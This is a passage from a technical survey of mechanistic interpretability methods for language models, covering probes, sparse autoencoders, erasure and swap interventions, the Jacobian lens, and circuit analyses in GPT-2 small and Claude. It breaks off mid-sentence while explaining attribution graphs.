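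To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers can search a dataset for the inputs that activate it most, or generate an input that activates it even more, then look for what these inputs have in common. Network Dissection made this systematic for image models by comparing each neuron's activations with visual concepts that people had annotated in the images.

The approach does not scale well because large models have millions of neurons and, as Davies and Khakzar note, there is no generally accepted way to pick the ones worth studying. Many neurons are also *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron may fire for both cats and the fronts of cars, but a researcher who looks only at the ten inputs that activate it most strongly may see only cats.

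Superposition would explain why polysemantic neurons exist. Take a layer with two neurons that has to store three features, and give the features these directions:

$$u_1=(1,0),\qquad u_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad u_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The three feature directions point 120 degrees apart, so any two have an inner product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, the activation is $u_1$. Its inner products with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a ReLU turns these into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are active together, the activation is $u_1+u_2$, and the result is 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The active features can still be identified, but their strengths are halved. The scheme therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. It also makes the first neuron polysemantic, because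 all three features change its value.

With more neurons, the directions can be much closer to perpendicular, which reduces interference. Davies and Khakzar cite a result that the number of directions that can fit without exceeding a given level of overlap grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A large model therefore has room for superposition. The result doesn't show that the model uses superposition, though the methods below mostly assume that it does.

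Most current work treats directions in activation space as the units of analysis. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the inner product of an activation $h$ with some direction $v$ measures how strongly a property is present. But an ordered quantity, such as the number of characters in a line, could instead lie along a curve, with neighbouring counts close together and no separate direction for each count. Experiments now give considerable support to the hypothesis that *some* properties have linear encodings, but no experiment on one property can establish the much stronger hypothesis that all of them do.

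### Training a probe

If the researcher knows which property she is looking for, she can train a probe. She collects sentences with known labels, runs the model on them, and records the activation $h$ at the chosen layer and token position. A linear probe for grammatical number then estimates

$$p(\text{plural}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Training the probe adjusts $w$ and $b$ to lower the cross-entropy loss while the model's weights stay fixed. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes and gives the direction along which the probe reads the property. Researchers who work on image models call such a vector a Concept Activation Vector. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences that were not in its training data.

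If the sentences she holds back contain the same nouns as the training sentences, the probe can do well by learning a list of plural nouns, and its accuracy would be only weak evidence that the model has sorted nouns by number. The more parameters the probe has, the longer the list it can learn. Davies and Khakzar give the extreme example of image-captioning systems that consist of a fixed image encoder and a language model trained to turn the encoder's activations into text. The language model is formally a probe of the encoder, but its fluent captions don't show that the encoder represents English grammar.

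In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test of whether a probe could score well by memorising words. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. The control-task gap is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer both reached about 97% accuracy on parts of speech, using the first layer of the language model ELMo. The linear probe had a gap of about 26 points and the other a gap of less than 5, so the nonlinear probe could have learned nearly any labelling of the words. Layers can also rank differently by gap than by accuracy. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the first but a larger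 gap, so it is not obvious which layer represents parts of speech better.

This is a good reason to begin with linear probes, but not to use only them. Davies and Khakzar point out that only the final layer of a classifier has to make its classes linearly separable, and that earlier layers may well encode information nonlinearly. A nonlinear probe with a large control-task gap would also be good evidence. Other baselines help, such as training the same probe on the activations of a network with random weights.

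Neither a probe's accuracy nor its gap over a control task can show that the model uses the property. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, and in one of its best-known results, researchers argued from probe accuracies at different depths of BERT that the model processes language in the same order as a classical text-processing system, with surface features first, then syntax, then meaning. The probes showed at which layers each kind of information was easy to read, but not that later layers used it. There was also no particular reason to think that the categories of a classical system were the most important ones in BERT.

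### Learning a dictionary

If the researcher has no list of properties to start from, she can train a sparse autoencoder, which tries to rewrite every activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d,$$

$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|.$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current input. The first term of the loss $L$ punishes a poor reconstruction $\hat h$, and the second punishes the use of many or strong features. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In the standard version the columns have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could make the second term as small as it liked by shrinking $f$ and lengthening the columns. Later variants replace the penalty, for instance by keeping only a fixed number of the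 strongest features. (Transcoders, a related kind of dictionary, serve to trace operations.)

The idea goes back to work on sparse coding in the 1990s, and by mid-2024 researchers had applied it to models with billions of parameters. In the largest study at the time, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features. The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in images and in text in many languages. It also responds weakly to other famous bridges and San Francisco sights.

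People cannot label millions of features by hand, so another language model usually writes the labels from the inputs that activate each feature most. Each label is a hypothesis. One test is to give it to someone who has not seen the examples and check whether they can predict which new texts will activate the feature. Another is to strengthen the feature while the model runs. Strengthening the Golden Gate feature made the model mention the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. Davies and Khakzar worry about scale, because errors can compound when one language model writes millions of labels and another grades them, and because a few striking features don't show what share of the rest have any clear meaning.

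A deeper problem is that the loss has a minimum for any set of activations, so the autoencoder will always return a dictionary, whether or not the model builds its activations from sparse features. Barez and colleagues list duplicated features, feature splitting, feature absorption and instability across random seeds among the known failure modes of these autoencoders.

*Splitting* occurs when a larger dictionary divides a broad feature into narrower ones, such as "punctuation" into "comma" and "full stop". This need not be an error, but it means that the dictionary size the researcher chose partly determines what counts as one feature. *Absorption* is worse, because a general feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a feature that seemed to mark words beginning with S but failed to activate on some of them. Suppose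 the activation for "short" is $s+t$, where $s$ stands for "begins with S", $t$ stands for the word itself, and the two are orthogonal unit vectors. Two separate features reconstruct it at a penalty of $2\lambda$, while a single feature along $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs it equally well at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore tends to combine the first letter with the word in the feature for "short", and the general feature stops activating on that word. A researcher who looked only at what activates the general feature would not notice the omission, because every example would begin with S.

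In the 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 131,000 features, trained on activations from the open model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were learned by both autoencoders. A feature that only one autoencoder learned may still correspond to something in the model, but neither set of features can be the definitive list of what the model represents.

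In the same year, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). The features scored about as well under an automated labelling procedure as those of trained transformers. A random transformer has learned nothing, so the text itself probably has a sparse structure, some of which survives a pass through random layers. A feature with a convincing label may therefore describe the text rather than anything the model has learned. A simple control, at least in principle, is to run the same procedure on a random network and count only what the trained one adds.

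*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with probes on raw activations. The comparison covered conditions in which good features ought to help, such as scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The feature probes did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. So if the property is known in advance, a probe on raw activations is the better starting point. The reason to use a sparse autoencoder is that it can find properties nobody thought of, which this comparison did not test.

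### Erasing a property, and what later layers recover

Harding's test for use asks whether the output gets worse once the property is gone. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran a test of this kind on BERT. Their method starts from a linear probe with a direction $w$ of length 1 and removes the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h-(w\cdot h)\,w.$$

Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property along another. The researchers therefore train a second probe on the edited activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. They then run the rest of the network on the edited activations and measure how much worse it predicts words.

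Each removal deletes a dimension, and a network that has lost hundreds of dimensions will perform badly regardless of what they encoded. The group therefore compared each erasure with the removal of the same number of random directions. In another control, they gave the network the property's true labels after the erasure, which should restore performance if losing the property caused the damage.

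The main result was that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much BERT depended on it. For example, phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but erasing that information left BERT's predictions almost unchanged, whereas erasing part-of-speech information made them much worse. This undermined the inference, made in many papers in the preceding years, that high probe accuracy is evidence of use. It also gave the group a reason to re-examine the claim that BERT repeats the classical processing order.

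The results for grammatical number were more favourable to the original hypothesis. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* tested erasure on subject-verb agreement, a task that requires number, and reports that BERT relies on a linear encoding to make the verb agree. It also reports that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs, and identifies the layers where the information passes from one to the other. This is good evidence for the linear representation hypothesis in one case. The separate encodings also reveal a risk in the method, since training a probe on nouns and erasing its direction everywhere would leave the number of the verbs in place.

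Elazar and colleagues found, however, that after they erased a property at one layer, linear probes could often read it from a later layer. The later layers receive only the edited activations, so the information must have survived the erasure in a form that linear probes could not detect. For example, let two coordinates $a$ and $b$ each be 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the property be whether they are equal. A linear probe trained on $a$ and $b$ does no better than chance, so the procedure finds nothing to remove. But one layer of ReLU units can compute whether they are equal, and a linear probe can then read the property from that layer's output.

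Davies and Khakzar take recovery as possible evidence against the hypothesis that models encode such properties in linear subspaces. They reason that if BERT encoded them only linearly, nothing would remain to recover. Some information about the property must have survived the erasure, but the model's own encoding of it may still have been linear. For example, an activation that still identifies the word "cats" contains enough information to work out that the word is plural. BERT could have lost its only linear encoding of number to the erasure and rebuilt it from the identity of the word. Recovery does show that the intervention was incomplete. If the model's behaviour did not change, the experiment hasn't shown that the property goes unused, because the model may have recovered it.

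Nonlinear methods can erase a property more thoroughly by targeting whatever a flexible probe can detect. But more powerful interventions can also do more damage to other information, which makes it harder to attribute a change in behaviour to the loss of the target property. No existing method guarantees that erasure is both complete and selective. Even perfect erasure would not resolve non-identifiability, because removing either of two properties may have the same effect.

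### Steering and swapping

A researcher can also add a property instead of removing it, by adding a multiple of some direction $v$ to the activation, $h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$, and observing the output. This is called steering, and turning up the Golden Gate feature was an example. If steering produces a behaviour, the direction is enough to produce it, though perhaps only at a strength that never occurs in normal operation. Erasure instead tests whether the model needs something along the direction, which it does if erasing the direction harms the behaviour.

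A swap avoids the most extreme values. Say that $v_s$ and $v_t$ are directions for two concepts, such as *spider* and *ant*, and let $V$ be the matrix with these two columns. The researcher works out the coordinates of the activation along them, $c=V^{\dagger}h$ (where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), and exchanges the two numbers:

$$h' = h+V(\sigma(c)-c),$$

where $\sigma$ stands for the exchange. Everything at right angles to both directions stays as it was. The activation is now about as "ant" as it used to be "spider", which is a more natural state than one with ten times the usual amount of ant. Its selectivity still depends on whether the two directions carry anything besides the two concepts.

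### Verbalizable representations

The most extensive use of swaps so far is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. They wanted to find the representations that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, needs neither labels nor a trained dictionary. For each layer $\ell$ it averages the effect of a small change in the residual stream on the final layer:

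$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average runs over positions $t$, over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and over a thousand prompts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that each vector is the direction in which a small push raises its token's score most steeply, on average over contexts. Averaging is important because, in a single prompt, an activation might raise the score of "eight" because it represents a spider and the question is about legs. Over a thousand prompts, such effects should mostly cancel, leaving the tendency to say "spider".

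An older tool, the logit lens, omits the correction and reads intermediate layers as if they used the final layer's coordinates. It works well in late layers and poorly in early ones. Another older tool, the tuned lens, is a linear map trained to predict the model's final output from an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip intermediate steps and give the final answer, because it learns whatever correlates with the output.

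The group defines the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, the J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the activations' variance. The readouts make little sense in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to the next token. In between, they often contain words for things that appear in neither the prompt nor the output.

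For example, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" activates the vector for *spider* in the middle layers. Swapping it for *ant* changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that need an unstated intermediate fact, swapping in a random alternative produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The vector for *spider* might already partly encode "8", in which case the swap could change the answer directly. However, swaps of the intermediate fact took effect about 17% earlier in the network than direct swaps of the answer, as expected if the model first works out the animal and then the number of legs.

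J-lens vectors are defined in terms of the model's output, so it would not be surprising if they influenced what the model reports. A more informative experiment used directions computed without the J-lens. For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers averaged activations to get a direction for the unstated fact, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside held only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28% of trials, and on only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values. Most of what a probe detects about a concept can therefore be nearly irrelevant to a given use of it, and a component's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance.

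The experiments on language identity show that a model can represent a property during several tasks but use it in only some of them. While the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced its representation of *Spanish* with that of *French*. The model then answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. *Spanish* appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so the readout alone could not show which tasks used it.

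Line length is a similar case. A model that continues a text with regular line breaks must keep track of how many characters it has written. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. In the first task, the model broke lines at about the right column, so it evidently uses another encoding of line length for that purpose. The swap changed the encoding used to answer the question but not the one used to break lines, so there is no single test of whether the model uses line length.

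Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space as something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available to many processes in the brain at once. Consistent with this, removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice knowledge questions. The semantic findings do not depend on this comparison.

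The group acknowledges several limits of the lens. It can name only concepts that have a one-token name, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It returns an unstructured list, so *spider*, *legs* and *eight* may all appear without any indication of how they relate. Some readouts make no sense, and a swap can fail because the concept's actual direction differs from that of the token. One test required the same swap to work for several different questions about a country, an animal, a month or a number. It succeeded on 76 of 192 trials, and on 101 at double strength. Most failures came where the original concept had been weak in the J-lens before the swap.

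*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects comments that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a shared format that many parts of the network can read, and that the J-lens roughly approximates it. He expects the J-lens to be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. He thinks its errors matter more in interventions than in reading, because intervening on a noisy direction removes only part of a concept and disturbs other things. He sees a similar role for sparse autoencoders, which he expects to catch more of the important concepts but also many more unimportant ones.

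### Signs that a semantic claim has failed

A probe may detect a property that is merely correlated with the intended one. In "The keys are on the table", the subject is also the noun closest to the verb. If most of the training sentences are like this, a probe for the subject's number may have learned the number of the nearest noun, and it will pass any test on similar sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the subject is plural but the noun just before the verb is singular. If the probe's accuracy falls well below chance on such sentences, it did not learn the subject's number, although the activations do encode the number of *some* noun.

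The effect of one intervention can sometimes be explained by another. With two junior researchers, Nanda repeated several of the J-lens experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping an unstated fact, such as *France* in a question about the capital of a certain country, seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer, *Paris*, always worked better. The two may be linearly related in this model, so that swapping *France* partly swaps *Paris* too. If so, the result doesn't support the claim that Qwen first represents the country and uses it to find the capital, even though the output changed as the claim predicts. The difference in depth was evidence against this explanation in Claude, but there was no evidence against it in Qwen.

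It is also a bad sign when interventions that should have similar effects do not. The same group noticed that Chinese tokens for "what does this mean" appeared in Qwen's J-lens on ambiguous sentences. Steering against them made the model miss jokes. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it praised the nutritional value of eggs. This suggests that the model uses these representations to resolve ambiguity. But removing the directions had little effect, and steering at any single position had none. The removal may have been incomplete, or steering may have made the model miss jokes for other reasons. The group calls the finding preliminary. Until someone explains the discrepancy, there is better evidence that the model represents the sentence as ambiguous than that it uses this representation to work out the meaning.

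A failed intervention can refute a semantic claim only if the researcher knows that the model can do the task and that the intervention changed the property, including in later layers. The group also failed to reproduce the findings on rhyme and multi-step arithmetic, and suspects either its own mistake or a model too weak for the tasks. If the model cannot plan a rhyme, there is no planned rhyme for the intervention to swap.

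## Establishing which operations a model performs

Even if we know that a model represents the subject's grammatical number and uses it to choose the verb, we may not know how it gets from one to the other. To find out, researchers treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry the output of one component to another. They search for a circuit, a part of this graph that produces the behaviour, and then try to work out what each component in it does.

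### Choosing the smallest parts

Most circuits that researchers have described in language models consist of attention heads and MLP layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and researchers still use it because it is small enough to search for circuits. Each head or MLP layer can read what any earlier one added to the residual stream, so even at this coarse level the graph of connections has about 32,000 edges if a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs.

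When researchers treat a component as a single node, they cannot see what its parts do separately. An attention head that does two jobs appears as one node, and finding that the MLP in layer 9 matters does not show which of its 3,072 neurons matter. Using neurons as nodes gives more detail, but a large model has too many to test one at a time. Also, no single neuron corresponds to an operation that acts on a direction spread over hundreds of them.

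Learned features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder, are easier to label, but a graph built from them omits whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Features can also hide an operation by splitting it up. Barez and colleagues point out that some tasks are more naturally described by operations such as "add 3" or "rotate a vector" than by lists of states. A dictionary might contain a separate feature for each position before and after the rotation, even though the model applies one matrix to all of them. Components of the weights could capture that matrix directly, but they are hard to interpret without knowing which activations they act on.

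### Finding the parts that matter

An ablation, or knockout, overwrites a part's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. *Zero ablation* uses zeros, which is simple but can do unrelated damage. If one coordinate of a head's output is always close to 5, later parts may depend on this constant, and setting it to 0 disturbs them even though the constant carries no information. *Mean ablation* uses the part's average output over a reference set of inputs, so it removes only what varies within that set. *Activation patching* uses the part's output on one other input, such as the same sentence with different names. In all three cases, the effect of a set of parts $S$ on an input $x$ is

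$$s_S(x)=M\big(f(x)\big)-M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow\tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement value and $M$ measures performance. A common choice for $M$ is the logit difference. A logit is the score that a model gives a token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the logit of the right token minus that of a chosen wrong one.

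The replacement value partly determines which task the experiment tests. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler produced from a known program. The transformer outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". The program uses one edge only for the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Patching that edge from another input therefore changes nothing and makes the edge seem irrelevant, while zero ablation destroys the position and makes the edge seem essential. Both results are correct, but working out the position is part of the task only under zero ablation.

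The result also depends on whether an experiment removes a part's normal output or restores it. Suppose two heads each copy the right name, and either is enough to produce the answer. Removing one head's output from a normal run has no effect, so that head looks unimportant. But if the rest of the network runs on altered input, restoring either head's normal output restores the answer. If both heads are necessary, removing one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't repair it.

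A component's output reaches all later components, so patching it mixes its direct effect with effects that pass through other components. *Path patching* changes that output only as one chosen later component receives it. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this into an automatic search called ACDC. The search starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. For each edge into a node, it substitutes the value from an altered input and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. If the substitution increases that distance by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. Later decisions depend on earlier deletions, so the order in which ACDC tests edges can affect the result.

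One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was worse at finding heads that make the right answer less likely, because deleting them improves the score. In a task described below, it missed all of these heads when it optimised the logit difference.

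ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge. *Edge attribution patching* estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$s_{ij}\approx\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_{ij}}\cdot\big(h_{ij}^{\text{clean}}-h_{ij}^{\text{corrupt}}\big).$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is what part $i$ sends to part $j$, on the normal ("clean") and the altered ("corrupt") input. The estimate can fail badly when the effect is nonlinear. For example, let $M=\min(1,h)$, with $h=3$ on the clean input and $h=0$ on the corrupt one. Patching lowers $M$ from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $h=3$ is zero, so the estimate is zero. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient between $h=0$ and $h=3$, which gives 1/3. Multiplying this by the change in $h$, which is 3, gives the correct effect of 1.

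### The induction circuit

Researchers at Anthropic described one of the first circuits in a transformer language model in 2021. The model had two attention layers and no MLPs. On "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which a tokenizer may split into "Vern", "on", "Durs", "ley", "and", "Petunia", "Durs", the circuit works as follows:

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each token to the one before it. At "ley", it adds a vector to the stream that encodes "the token before this one was Durs".
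2. In the second layer, the *induction head* at the final "Durs" forms a query that matches positions preceded by "Durs". The best match is "ley".
3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "ley".

Leaving aside layer normalisation and position, let $e$ stand for the vectors that tokens start with and $p_{\text{Durs}}$ for what the previous-token head has added at "ley". The score that decides whether the induction head attends to "ley" is then, before scaling,

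$$(W_Q e_{\text{Durs}})^\top W_K(e_{\text{ley}}+p_{\text{Durs}})=(W_Q e_{\text{Durs}})^\top W_K e_{\text{ley}}+(W_Q e_{\text{Durs}})^\top W_K\,p_{\text{Durs}}.$$

The match comes from the last term. Without the previous-token head, the key at "ley" would contain nothing about "Durs", so a single attention layer could not carry out this procedure. If this account is correct, patching in the previous-token head's output at "ley" from a text where "ley" follows a different token should make the induction head stop attending to "ley".

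The claim about this circuit is unusually strong because it specifies the operations, their order and the information passed between them. Barez and colleagues add that head ablations confirm the causal role of induction heads in attention-only models, and that these heads appear abruptly in training, just as the models get better at using context. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

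A later test suggests that the circuit is the same for different kinds of repeated text. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) built variants of several tasks, searched for a circuit on each variant, and tested it on the others. For repeated sequences, the circuits transferred in both directions in all nine pairs (three pairs in each of three models). This shows that the same connections suffice for each variant, but doesn't independently confirm the three steps.

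### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was, when published, the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. It studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. On sentences from 15 such templates, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

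The group proposed that the model finds all the names in the sentence, removes any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. They found 26 attention heads in seven classes that seemed to do this:

| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Just after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to this position |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write down its position |
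| Induction heads | Second "John" | Attend to the token after the first "John"; also signal its position |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Last token | Attend to the second "John" and keep the name movers off "John" |
| Name mover heads (3) | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads (2) | Last token | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | Last token | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

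The group worked backwards from the output. To remove information about who was giving to whom, they took replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Path patching showed that three heads in the last layers directly raised the logit difference. To test whether these heads copy names, the group fed name tokens through the heads' weights as if each head attended only to that token. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. In the next round of patching, the group looked for earlier heads that influence the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads.

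Further patching showed that the earlier heads mostly pass the S-inhibition heads a pointer to a position in the text, which the three-step algorithm does not mention. Changing the signal about the position of the first "John" lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of the effect of patching those heads.

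Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit against three criteria. Here $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ is now the full model, and $C$ is the circuit, run with all other heads mean-ablated.

- *Faithfulness* requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.
- *Completeness* requires the two to stay close after the same knockouts, so that $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small for every set of heads $K$ in the circuit. (This is separate from the completeness of an intervention.)
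- *Minimality* requires that each head $v$ matter in some situation: there must be a set $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ large.

A completeness test can reveal a problem that a faithfulness test misses. If a model runs two copies of a circuit and needs only one, either copy is faithful. But if that copy is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty and the model still works. The indirect-object circuit passed this test when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, but a search for the worst case found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference. In the minimality test, every head contributed at least 1% of that difference in some situation, which is a small amount.

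Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it did much worse on the ordinary completeness tests. A researcher choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would have picked the less complete circuit.

The explanation covers only attention heads. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLP layers after the first made the model unable to do the task. All the MLP layers stayed active in the tests of the circuit, so the 87% figure measures the 26 heads together with MLPs that nobody had explained.

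### Redundant heads and counterweights

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find the eight backup heads. When they removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. A researcher who ran only this ablation might have concluded that the name movers do not matter. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads arose because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off activations and so favors networks that tolerate missing parts.

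Some of this compensation may not involve backup. Head 7 in layer 10, a negative head, suppresses names that earlier heads have promoted. If the name movers in layer 9 promote "Mary" less, this head has less to suppress, so the logit difference falls by less than the name movers' own contribution even if no other head takes over. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studies such counterweights by gradually changing the contribution of two name movers. It uses 300 pairs of prompts that differ only in which name plays which role, and swaps the heads' outputs between the prompts in each pair at seven strengths. These range from halving the heads' contribution to reversing it and making it seven times as large. A graded test is more informative than a knockout because a simple counterweight should change in proportion to the name movers' output, whereas a backup that starts only when they fail should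 not.

### What later tests found

The 87% figure depends heavily on the method of measurement. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit instead, it recovered far more of the logit difference, with a median well above 100%. Other combinations of measurement choices gave scores below zero. Even with the original kind of ablation, scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of the ablation used.

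Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the proposed algorithm more directly. They inserted "Mary was happy" after the first clause, so that both names now occur twice. An algorithm that removes all repeated names has no answer left. In another variant, "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. The full model still preferred "Mary", though less strongly, but the circuit did better than the model:

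| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The knockouts explain this result. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second "John", because the other paths had little effect on the original sentences. Testing the circuit knocks out those other paths. With the new prompts, the detecting heads therefore receive no input from the repeated "Mary", so the circuit can only suppress "John". The full model keeps those paths, and some of its heads divide their attention between the two names.

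The original description of the algorithm was therefore too simple, but it included the right heads. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found all the original heads again, with 92% and 85% overlap in edges. Most heads also kept their functions.

Another network with the same architecture may not need the same number of heads. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models that share its architecture and differ from one another only in random seed. All six solved the task with 98.9% to 99.8% accuracy. For each model, the group tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads to find the smallest one that transfers the answer from one prompt to another. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and the other models needed two each. When the threshold for the success rate was 0.95, some of the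 five needed two and others three, and the number for one model changed from two to three and back late in training. These numbers are far below 26 because the group looked for heads that are enough to transfer the answer, not for all the heads that help to compute it. A different number of heads doesn't necessarily mean a different algorithm, but a circuit found in one network is only a hypothesis about another.

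### Finding a circuit without specifying the algorithm

Circuit research had already turned up components that researchers did not anticipate, so Davies and Khakzar's objection that circuits in real language models had so far needed an algorithm specified in advance was too strong. If they had been right, circuit research could have confirmed only what researchers had already thought of. Wang and colleagues had a simple algorithm in mind, but it did not include the backup heads, negative heads and position pointers they found. ACDC needs a behaviour, a set of contrasting prompts and a threshold, but no algorithm. Conmy and colleagues mention an early case in which it pointed to unexpected token positions that help GPT-2 small choose the right pronoun.

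The objection does apply to the choice of task. Researchers decided that "indirect-object identification" was a single task, built sentences for it, and chose the contrast used in patching. Work since 2024 has tried to reduce these choices too.

**Attribution graphs.** In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, which describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, which applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method depends on *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so they can replace the layer's computation. In a *cross-layer* transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

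Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLPs with such features, and for each prompt they hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their actual values. The input to each feature is then a linear function of earlier features, apart from constant terms and errors, so its causes add up. Barez and colleagues give the contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ as

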